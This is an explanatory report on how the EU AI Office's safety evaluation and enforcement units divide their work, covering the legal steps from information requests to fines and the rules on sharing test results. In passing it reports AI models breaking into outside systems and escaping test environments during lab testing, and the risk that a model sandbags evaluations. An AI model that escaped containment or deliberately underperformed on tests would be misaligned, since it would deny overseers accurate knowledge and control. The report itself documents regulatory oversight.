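# The separation between safety evaluation and enforcement inside the EU AI Office

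## The AI Office, its two units and their tasks

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that implements the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Safety unit tests and assesses the most capable AI models. The tasks of its Regulation and Compliance unit include investigations and sanctions. Both units are in the same directorate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the companies whose models the Office examines.

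### What the Act asks of model providers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into chatbots, AI agents and other products. The provider of such a model is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Every provider must document certain information about its model and share this information with the authorities or with firms that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

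Providers of the most advanced models have more obligations because those models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, or large-scale harm. The Commission's list of such risks includes cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, models that escape human control, harm to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. These models are usually identified by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024) explains. The Office can also designate a model below that threshold after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Much of what the Office knows about the dangers of these models will come from their providers, whose documentation includes their own evaluation results and a description of their adversarial testing,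 in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish breaches. Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

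### A directorate of the Commission

The Commission set up the Office by its own decision of 24 January 2024, before the Act had passed. According to the law firm CMS (2024), it did so by reorganising Directorate A of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and the new structure took effect on 16 June 2024. The Office is not a legal entity separate from the Commission.

The powers in the Act belong to the Commission, which exercises them "acting through its European AI Office", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). CMS likewise says that the Commission imposes the fines, and compares the arrangement to that of the Directorate-General for Competition.

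Legally, neither unit holds the new enforcement powers, though press coverage tends to blur this. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying a Politico report, described AI Safety as a unit that would itself gain the power to demand access to models, impose fines and even ban models from the European market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, likewise wrote of "the unit wielding" the new powers. The distinction matters when test results are shared. If the evaluators and the enforcers worked for separate authorities, someone would have to ask what legal basis allowed a result to pass from one to the other. Because the two units belong to one directorate, sharing it is ordinary correspondence among colleagues unless a rule says otherwise.

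### Two task descriptions

The Office began with five units: Excellence in AI and Robotics (A1), Regulation and Compliance (A2), AI Safety (A3), AI Innovation and Policy Coordination (A4) and AI for Societal Good (A5). In 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* page also lists a sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Science, and two advisers outside the units, one for science and one for international affairs.

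Only A2 and A3 matter much for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission published a short description of each when it unveiled the Office in May 2024, and EUbusiness reproduced both. Soon after, IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, a biography of A2's first head, gave a fuller account of that unit's core task, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gave one of the work planned for A3. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives the briefest description, from the week enforcement began.

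| | Regulation and Compliance (A2) | AI Safety (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| At the launch, May 2024 (EUbusiness) | Coordinates the uniform application and enforcement of the Act; contributes to investigations and possible infringements; administers sanctions | Identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models |
| Fuller accounts | Ensures implementation and compliance; prepares guidance and secondary legislation; supports codes of practice and technical standards (IAPP) | Evaluates models with systemic risk; works with industry and others to identify risks and suitable mitigations (artificialintelligenceact.eu) |
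| At the start of enforcement, August 2026 (Politis) | AI regulation and compliance | How the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control |

Formally, A3 finds out what a model can do and A2 handles the legal consequences. Eunews (2024) reported at the launch that A2 would also work closely with the member states, whose authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act.

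The division between the units is less clear than the table suggests. A2 "contributes" to investigations, so others may contribute too, and a case about systemic risk would be hard to pursue without people who understand the model. The Commission's list of the Office's tasks includes testing as part of investigative work: "Investigating possible infringements of rules, including evaluations to assess model capabilities". Both units also work on codes of practice. The IAPP biography places support for them in A2, while tportal attributes the code for general-purpose models to A3.

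The best evidence of overlap is a recruitment notice. In the summer of 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in "the enforcement team" of the Office. The call covers both A2 and A3, and successful candidates join either unit according to their strengths and the Office's "evolving needs". Technology specialists would develop benchmarks and run model evaluations, but they would also detect, investigate and analyse possible infringements "as part of multidisciplinary case teams", which include legal officers. Operations specialists would triage incoming communications and track dealings with providers, and a paralegal might manage case files and help schedule evaluations.

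The job notice shows how the Commission intends to staff enforcement. The same person may test a model and investigate its maker, and none of the four job descriptions sets a condition on doing both. Because the notice lists what tasks "may include" and the posts are for 2027, it cannot establish how any present case team works.

Matthieu Delescluse, the head of A3, has described the work in a similar way. According to tportal, he said at an event in London in early 2026 that his unit was already in talks with most providers of the most advanced models. He added that, if necessary, "we" could move on to formal requests for information, access to models, corrective measures and, as a last resort, fines. He may have meant the Commission as a whole, but a provider in the audience would still have heard the head of the evaluation unit describe friendly talks and fines as stages of one process.

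### Who runs the units

Lucilla Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, has led the Office since its launch. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that most of her units had heads by mid-June. Kilian Gross, whose team had drafted the Commission's proposal for the Act, took over A2.

A3 went a year and a half without its own head, and tportal reports that Sioli ran the unit herself in the meantime. Bertuzzi (2025) revealed Delescluse's appointment on 19 December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, while tportal dates it to January 2026. Delescluse has about two decades of experience in digital policy, including telecoms and roaming charges, and a doctorate in neuroscience, but no direct background in AI safety. His staff have much of the technical knowledge.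 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, lists Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute among the unit's early recruits.

During the vacancy, there was little separation between the units' leadership. Gross was deputy director of the whole Office as well as head of A2, according to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a conference biography that lists both posts as former ones. So at least for a time, the Office's director ran the evaluators while her deputy ran the compliance lawyers. Any director of the Office will oversee both units, but a director who also manages one of them day to day sees much more of its raw material.

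Gross has since left A2. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported his new post on 26 November 2025. It is unclear who now heads A2, the unit whose job description includes sanctions. Neither the Commission's August 2026 notice on enforcement nor the reports by Soares and Politis name a successor.

The post of lead scientific adviser, by contrast, is now filled. The Commission's advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), described a role covering all the Office's work on general-purpose models, with a particular focus on testing and evaluation "in close collaboration with the 'Safety Unit'". Applications closed in December 2024, and a year later the post was still vacant. In August 2026 the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro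 Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* notice says that he will support the scientific assessment of models. He belongs to neither unit, so he is another person who may learn an evaluation's results.

The structure seems stable. DG CONNECT went through a large reorganisation on 1 July 2025, which *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described as an effort to strengthen its work on platforms, AI and cybersecurity. The organisation chart on the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page is dated 1 July 2026, a month before enforcement began. That is slight evidence against a later reshuffle, and the 2026 job notice still uses the names A2 and A3.

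### How many people

Counts of A3's staff in 2026 vary a little. Stan gives 36, tportal, citing Politico, gives 37, and a Commission official told Soares 38. Earlier in the year Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The sources do not explain the differences, but staff turnover or different ways of counting could explain them. The only figure for A2 is 34, from the official who spoke to Soares. Politis gives a total of 71 for the two units, which matches 34 for A2 and 37 for A3.

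CMS reported a plan for 140 staff across the whole Office in 2024. Transformer found more than 125 in autumn 2025, Virkkunen said more than 140 in her 2026 reply, and Soares's official gave 145 in July 2026. The Commission's web page still listed "more than 125" after May 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it.

The Commission has proposed 38 extra employees for the Office, but the allocation depends on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares reported on 30 July 2026. A widely syndicated AP story the next day wrongly implied that they were about to start work, saying the EU was expanding the Office "with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The roughly 40 contract posts in the job notice also depend on that budget, with first contracts of only one year, and none of these people had started work when enforcement began.

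The number of enforcement staff also depends on whether evaluators are counted. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", which fits the size of either unit alone. The Office has about 70 enforcement staff if evaluators are included, but a barrier that kept them out of cases would leave about half that number, and fewer people with the technical training to interpret test results.

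### A wider remit since July 2026

The Office's supervisory work grew just before its powers took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, concerns AI systems, meaning the finished products people use rather than the models inside them. The Office already had a role in overseeing systems whose maker had also developed the underlying model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), it now has exclusive responsibility for these systems, including when the model and system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The Office also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, the services with the heaviest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

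The Office's exclusive remit does not cover AI in products already subject to EU product-safety legislation, certain high-risk systems, or systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. The amendment also gave the Office more investigative tools, including on-site inspections.

This makes what one unit learns more relevant to what the other enforces. Outside the exceptions, a company that makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it now answers to the Office for both. If A3 tests the model for its capacity to manipulate people, one of the systemic risks on the Commission's list, the results could also bear on whether the chatbot breaks the Act's separate ban on certain manipulative systems, which carries higher maximum fines. The Office also receives information from outside through separate channels, opened in August 2026, for complaints about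 AI systems under its supervision, for whistleblowers, and for firms that build on other companies' models. The Commission promises to treat these submissions confidentially.

### One institution, two jobs

Few governments have put safety evaluation and enforcement in the same office. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, far more than the AI Office, but Transformer noted that Britain had no law equivalent to the AI Act for it to implement. A company can show such an institute a dangerous test result without disclosing it to the authority that might fine it.

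During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating both companies by mid-October, with some doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. A provider in that position has good reason to be frank with engineers who can help it understand what went wrong, but guarded with lawyers who may build a case against it. At the AI Office, the engineers and lawyers work in one directorate and may belong to the same case team. Because the office both learns about risks and punishes breaches, it may matter who inside it knows what.

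## From a request for information to a fine: who acts at each step

Suppose a company offers an advanced AI model in the EU and the AI Office suspects its safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. The Commission can discuss the problem informally, request documents, test the model, ask for changes, open proceedings and finally impose a fine. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act contain most of these powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

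The four articles and the implementing regulation assign each step to "the Commission" or "the AI Office", without naming a unit or specifying which official signs. In general, the AI Office holds dialogues with providers and conducts evaluations, while the Commission sends requests, appoints outside experts, makes a provider's promises binding and imposes fines. Which unit does the work mostly has to be inferred from the two task descriptions and the 2026 job notice.

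### Dialogue before any formal step

The Office prefers to start with dialogue. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office held such dialogues during the year before August 2026 and expected to continue or intensify them afterwards.

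The Office also receives documents without asking for them. Providers use a secure platform, EU SEND, to notify the European Commission of models with systemic risk, report serious incidents, and submit their safety frameworks and model reports. In the example, the Office may therefore know a good deal about the model's cyber capabilities before it sends a formal letter.

The dialogue can produce explanations or a change in the company's practices without anyone having to sign a decision. Delescluse's remarks in London are evidence that his unit, A3, conducts these talks for the most advanced models. There is no similar evidence for talks about copyright or training data.

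The Act also lets the Office start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting information, model access or corrective measures. Before a request for access, the talks can cover the provider's own tests and safeguards. The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach, but an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, just as a request for information does.

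### The request for information

*Article 91*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider must draw up under the Act, or any additional information needed to assess the provider's compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information, and it remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers reply on its behalf. The scientific panel can also prompt a request when it needs information for its own tasks.

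In the example, the Commission might ask how the company tested the model for cyber offence and what it did about the results. Those are technical questions, but the Commission can require answers that go beyond the existing documentation only if they are necessary for assessing compliance. So if A3's engineers need such answers and the company will not volunteer them, they must formally seek them through a compliance inquiry.

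The Commission sends the request and receives documents and written answers. A3 probably drafts and reads the technical questions on systemic risk, while A2 checks the legal basis and the deadline. The job notice mentions mixed case teams, which supports this division of work only indirectly.

### The formal evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the Office may evaluate a model. The first is to assess the provider's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states.

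This article makes it difficult to strictly separate safety work from enforcement, because the same Office evaluates models for both purposes and has the same means of access. In the example, the Office could rely on the compliance ground if the company's answers had been inadequate, or go directly to the systemic-risk ground if the model was advanced enough.

The Commission requests access by a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the connection. Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists the possible forms of access:

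- use through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends queries to a model
- internal access, which can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have
- the source code and the model weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- inspection and modification of the system's state during an interaction.

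The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the evaluators' access, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the tests.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported both provisions when the Commission consulted on a draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) warned that a provider that could watch the tests could adapt its model's behaviour to them. He also explained why access through an API may not be enough. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it acknowledged that its setup was not robust to "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. METR could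 not rule this out without access to the model's internal reasoning.

Uuk made two further requests that the final text does not expressly meet. He wanted the Commission to have access to models with and without their safeguards, since tests of the finished version alone may miss dangerous capabilities. The wide access in Article 2 might cover this, but the article does not mention different versions. He also asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, but the regulation lets the Commission decide how long an evaluation lasts.

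A3's task description suggests that this unit would run the tests and interpret the results. The implementing regulation does not prescribe a form for the results or specify who inside the Commission receives them. The regulation restricts logging, which keeps information about the tests from the company, but it has no equivalent restriction on what the evaluators share with colleagues who might prepare a fine.

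### Outside experts and their independence

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Article 3 requires the Commission, when assessing an expert's independence from providers, to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources; earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential but available to the Commission. A provider may submit a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

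The Future of Life Institute considered the draft's independence criteria too weak. Uuk compared them with the rules of two EU agencies that assess products affecting public health:

| | Period covered | Relationships covered |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rules for AI evaluators | 12 months for contracts | Contracts, shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources |
| European Medicines Agency | 3 years for employment in the pharmaceutical industry | Also consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or pay |
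| European Food Safety Authority | 5 years for declared interests | Investments, employment, consultancy, advisory bodies, research funding and intellectual property, among others |

Both agencies publish their experts' declarations of interest, but the draft did not require AI evaluators to make one. Uuk also objected that the Commission only had to take the listed relationships into account, and that the list omitted research funding, seats on advisory boards and access to a provider's computing resources. Such access can matter a great deal to an AI researcher who has no contract with the provider.

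Uuk recognised that the comparison has a practical limit, because far fewer people can test an advanced AI model than can assess a medicine, and many of them have worked for the companies concerned. He therefore proposed a transition until 2 August 2028, during which only current ties would restrict an appointment. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the preceding 12 months would exclude an expert. Ties from the two years before those 12 months would count only if they were with the provider under evaluation. He also called for public declarations covering three years and a 12-month restriction, after an appointment, on joining a provider or forming other ties with one.

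The one clear change in the final text is that every appointed expert must now make a declaration of interest. The text also requires experts to remain independent throughout their appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on an expert's independence, though Uuk had wanted this to be mandatory.

Otherwise the criticism still largely applies. The stated minimum period for contracts is 12 months, and a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Article 3 does not require declarations to be published or restrict later employment. The regulation requires the provider's outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the unredacted case file to tell the Commission if they join the provider or a company in the same market within three years of the investigation. It places no such duty on the evaluators after their appointment ends.

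All these rules concern independence from AI companies. They do not require outside experts to be independent of the officials who may later use their findings against a provider, and they do not cover A3's own staff.

### Corrective measures and binding commitments

Suppose the tests confirm that the model gives effective help with cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may now ask the provider to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also ask the provider to take measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.

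This last kind of measure legally requires a finding by the evaluators. The Commission cannot substitute a newspaper report, a complaint or even the provider's own admission, however convincing. So A3 would have to give at least its conclusion to whoever prepares the request.

The Office may start another structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the company offers to reduce the risk, for example by blocking certain cyber tasks, the Commission can make that commitment binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action, which may end the case without a fine. A3 probably judges whether the proposed safeguard would work, and A2 probably makes it enforceable, but neither the Act nor the implementing regulation confirms this division.

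### Opening proceedings and acting before they open

The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can request information, evaluate a model or ask for measures before opening them, because Article 5 of the implementing regulation preserves those powers. A3 could therefore complete an evaluation before anyone formally accuses the company of a breach.

In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation appears to establish a breach. The technical evidence would most likely come from A3.

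Uuk had asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures could apply to models already on the market, and to allow them after proceedings had opened, but the final text does neither. The Commission could probably still use Article 93 to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model while a case is open, which would make this gap matter less in practice.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them if the provider gave misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Evaluators who keep testing a model after a case has closed may therefore find a reason to reopen it.

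### Preliminary findings, the case file and the reply

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. A2 probably leads the drafting of these findings, judging by its task description. In a case about cyber risks, A2's lawyers would need A3 to explain what the tests measured and how certain the results are.

The provider can consult the case file only after it receives these findings. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents on the file without redactions, under terms that the Commission sets. These advisers may not be employees of the provider and may not share the contents with it.

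A provider's right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, although the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. An A3 engineer's working note to a colleague in A2 is probably an internal document, so the provider cannot demand to see it. But if the Commission mentions the note in its preliminary findings, the provider should receive it, subject to redactions. Evaluators therefore cannot know in advance which of their notes a provider will read.

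The company has at least 21 days to reply, and may request an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its observations may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that serve only as evidence. It can challenge both the legal argument and the tests. A2 would probably manage the file and the legal points, while A3 or the outside experts would be best able to answer claims that an evaluation was flawed.

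### The fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant rules. It can also fine a provider that ignores an information request, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuses access to its model or fails to comply with a requested measure. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for not cooperating even if nobody establishes that its model is dangerous.

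The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made. Unit A2 administers sanctions, so it would probably prepare the decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The five-year limit runs from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. Court proceedings suspend the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for completing an evaluation or deciding a case.

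Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication. Early cases about the substantive duties will therefore have to concern newer models.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information on two subjects. The safety requests covered protection against cyberattacks and physical intrusion, including theft of a model by people or other AI systems. They also covered the access companies give external evaluators, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitor a model after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarised an interview with Virkkunen. Virkkunen later said the Commission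 had also sent companies guidance on conducting an external evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal compliance dialogues, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Commission asked them to provide those summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

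The figure of more than 30 companies more likely covers the safety and copyright requests together than the copyright requests alone. Mondaq and Nemko Digital both state that it applies to the copyright requests, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier used it for the requests as a whole, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October, Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 10 companies had received the safety requests and about 20 the copyright requests. Her figures are approximate, but they add up to about 30, and her copyright figure is well below that.

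Sources also disagree about when the first requests went out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know when the letters arrived. His date also fits *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post on enforcement that Virkkunen published that weekend, since 29 August was a Saturday. The first requests went out on 24 August or, if Mätzler's date is slightly wrong, by 26 August at the latest.

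A more important question is whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In October, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision, and that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system under the Office's exclusive supervision, but can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 contains no such option for general-purpose models.

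The August requests were therefore binding, despite their title. They went to model providers, which must supply the information under Article 91 and can be fined under Article 101 if they do not. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August. "Simple" in the title most likely means that the Commission sent a letter without first adopting a formal decision. A company might still argue that the title misled it, particularly because Article 91 requires a request to mention fines for bad answers but not fines for failing to reply. That argument could affect the size of a penalty, but it would not remove the duty to reply.

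No public account identifies which unit handled the safety requests or the copyright requests. The safety requests match A3's work so closely that its staff almost certainly helped to write them or to assess the replies. The copyright requests look more like work for A2, which deals with compliance and guidance, though this inference is weaker. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions", which suggests that the two units may have contributed to the same set of letters.

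### What has followed since August

Several outlets repeated the October report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) attributed the report to Euronews, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the Commission's action as the launch of an investigation. They were describing a request for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were also the subjects of the August safety requests. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen had confirmed on 9 October that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The outlets most likely used "investigation" as a stronger word for those requests.

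On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture and it had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

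In her account, the companies filed incident reports for safety purposes, and the Commission found them incomplete and used its enforcement powers to ask for more information. She did not identify who read the reports or who wrote the questions, so her account does not establish that one unit passed information to the other. Still, a provider that reports an incident should expect consequences beyond technical advice.

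Some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers a model still in testing, and any later case will face that doubt. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

No formal evaluation, opening of proceedings or fine under these powers had become public by early December 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that on 16 November the Office had updated its advisory forum on enforcement, but did not mention a new case. Mätzler's article of 2 December was still about the information requests. An evaluation could have begun without being announced, because the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's start or findings.

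### Steps, units and information

In this table, "documented" means that a public statement or task description supports the unit's role. The other unit entries are inferences.

| Step | Who acts in law | Unit likely to do the work | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | AI Office, without a formal decision | A3 for the most advanced models (documented); unclear for copyright | Notifications, incident reports, model reports | Explanations and changes in practice |
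| Request for information, Article 91 | Commission | A3 for safety questions; A2 for copyright and legal form | Gaps or doubts about compliance | Documents and written answers |
| Formal evaluation, Article 92 | AI Office, after consulting the Board; Commission requests access | A3 (documented), sometimes with outside experts | Access to the model, earlier answers | Test results and an assessment of risk |
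| Measures, Article 93 | Commission | A3 for technical advice; A2 for legal form | An evaluation's conclusion, if the measure is to reduce systemic risk | A request for changes or a binding commitment |
| Opening of proceedings or interim measures | Commission | A2, with evidence from A3 | Signs of a breach; for interim measures, also urgency | An open case or a temporary restriction |
| Preliminary findings | Commission | A2, with A3 explaining the tests | Documents and test results in the case file | The allegations and the right to consult the file |
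| Provider's reply | Provider | A2 for legal points; A3 for technical objections | Redacted documents for the provider, fuller access for its outside advisers | Up to 50 pages of observations, with evidence |
| Fine, Article 101 | Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice | A2 (documented for administering sanctions) | The findings and the provider's reply | A decision and the amount of the fine |

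## What the law says about passing information between the units

None of the published rules on the AI Office forbids an evaluator in the AI Safety unit (A3) from telling a colleague in Regulation and Compliance (A2) what a test revealed. Several rules require Commission staff to keep providers' information confidential, but most of them cover disclosure to people outside the Commission. The Commission's security rules also limit access within it, but they do so person by person, and a colleague working on the case would normally qualify.

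Suppose an A3 engineer is investigating a systemic risk by testing the model of the company suspected of weak safeguards against cyberattacks. She finds signs that the company left a failed safety test out of its documentation. The omission may be a breach for which the Commission can fine the company, which raises the question of whether she may tell A2.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule, requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets and source code (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 53, also reproduced there, expressly applies this rule to the documentation that every provider must draw up. Article 55 does the same for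 information obtained under the extra duties on models with systemic risk.

Article 78 treats the Commission as one body and does not distinguish between its units. An engineer who shares information with A2 therefore keeps it inside the institution that owes the duty of confidentiality. The interests that confidentiality should protect under the article include "inspections, investigations or audits" and administrative proceedings. It would be odd to use a rule meant partly to protect investigations to keep evidence from the investigators. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page supports this reading, since it gives the rule's purpose as trust and cooperation between Union and national authorities.

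The company's best argument under Article 78 rests on the duty to delete data once an authority no longer needs it for the purpose for which it was obtained. The company could claim that the Commission obtained the test data to investigate systemic risk, and that A3 should have deleted it afterwards instead of giving it to A2. But the same paragraph allows authorities to request data for the exercise of their powers under the Act, which include the power to fine. The duty also concerns the data collected, so it may not extend to the engineer's own conclusions. It probably limits how long A3 can keep the raw material without stopping A3 from passing it on in the meantime.

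It is hard to read an unstated ban on sharing information between units into Article 78, because the drafters wrote the restriction down where they wanted to limit access to particular staff. If a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation must stay on its premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right security clearance may see it. Article 78 has no equivalent restriction for general-purpose models. It even lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a suitable confidentiality arrangement is in place.

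Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a duty of professional secrecy. Officials may not disclose confidential information about companies, even after they leave the service. The European Commission's implementing regulation extends this duty to the outside experts who carry out evaluations. This duty too mainly restricts disclosure to the outside world, although the EU courts have also limited what the Commission may do with information it lawfully holds.

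### Limits on the use of information

The Commission had a chance to regulate its own use of test results. In December 2025, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a single implementing act would define how investigations, evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions work. The regulation that followed restricts how others use the Commission's documents; for instance, a provider's outside lawyers and experts may use what they see in the case file only for that case and related proceedings under the Act. The regulation sets no comparable limit on what A2 may do with A3's results.

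The regulation restricts the Commission from disclosing business secrets, but only those in documents it obtained for proceedings it has already opened. In the example it has opened none, so the test data depends on Article 78 and professional secrecy for protection.

The company has a better argument under Article 92 of the AI Act, which requires a request for access to a model to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use information from an investigation only for the purposes it stated when ordering that investigation. If the same principle applies to the Act, the company could argue that results from a systemic-risk evaluation cannot serve as evidence of a documentation breach.

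Even if the company won that argument, the engineer could still speak to A2. The Court added in *Dow Benelux* that the Commission may open a new inquiry to verify or supplement information it happened to obtain in an earlier one. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court accepted that national authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence, but said they did not have to undergo "acute amnesia" and could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case. On this reasoning, A2 could read the engineer's findings and use them to decide what to request from the company under Article 91. Gathering the evidence again would take time, and some of it might be lost.

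It is uncertain whether the principle applies. Both grounds for an evaluation are in the part of the Act on supervision, investigation and enforcement, which suggests the legislators saw evaluation and enforcement as parts of one activity. The Commission has not announced any formal evaluation, so the courts have had no occasion to decide.

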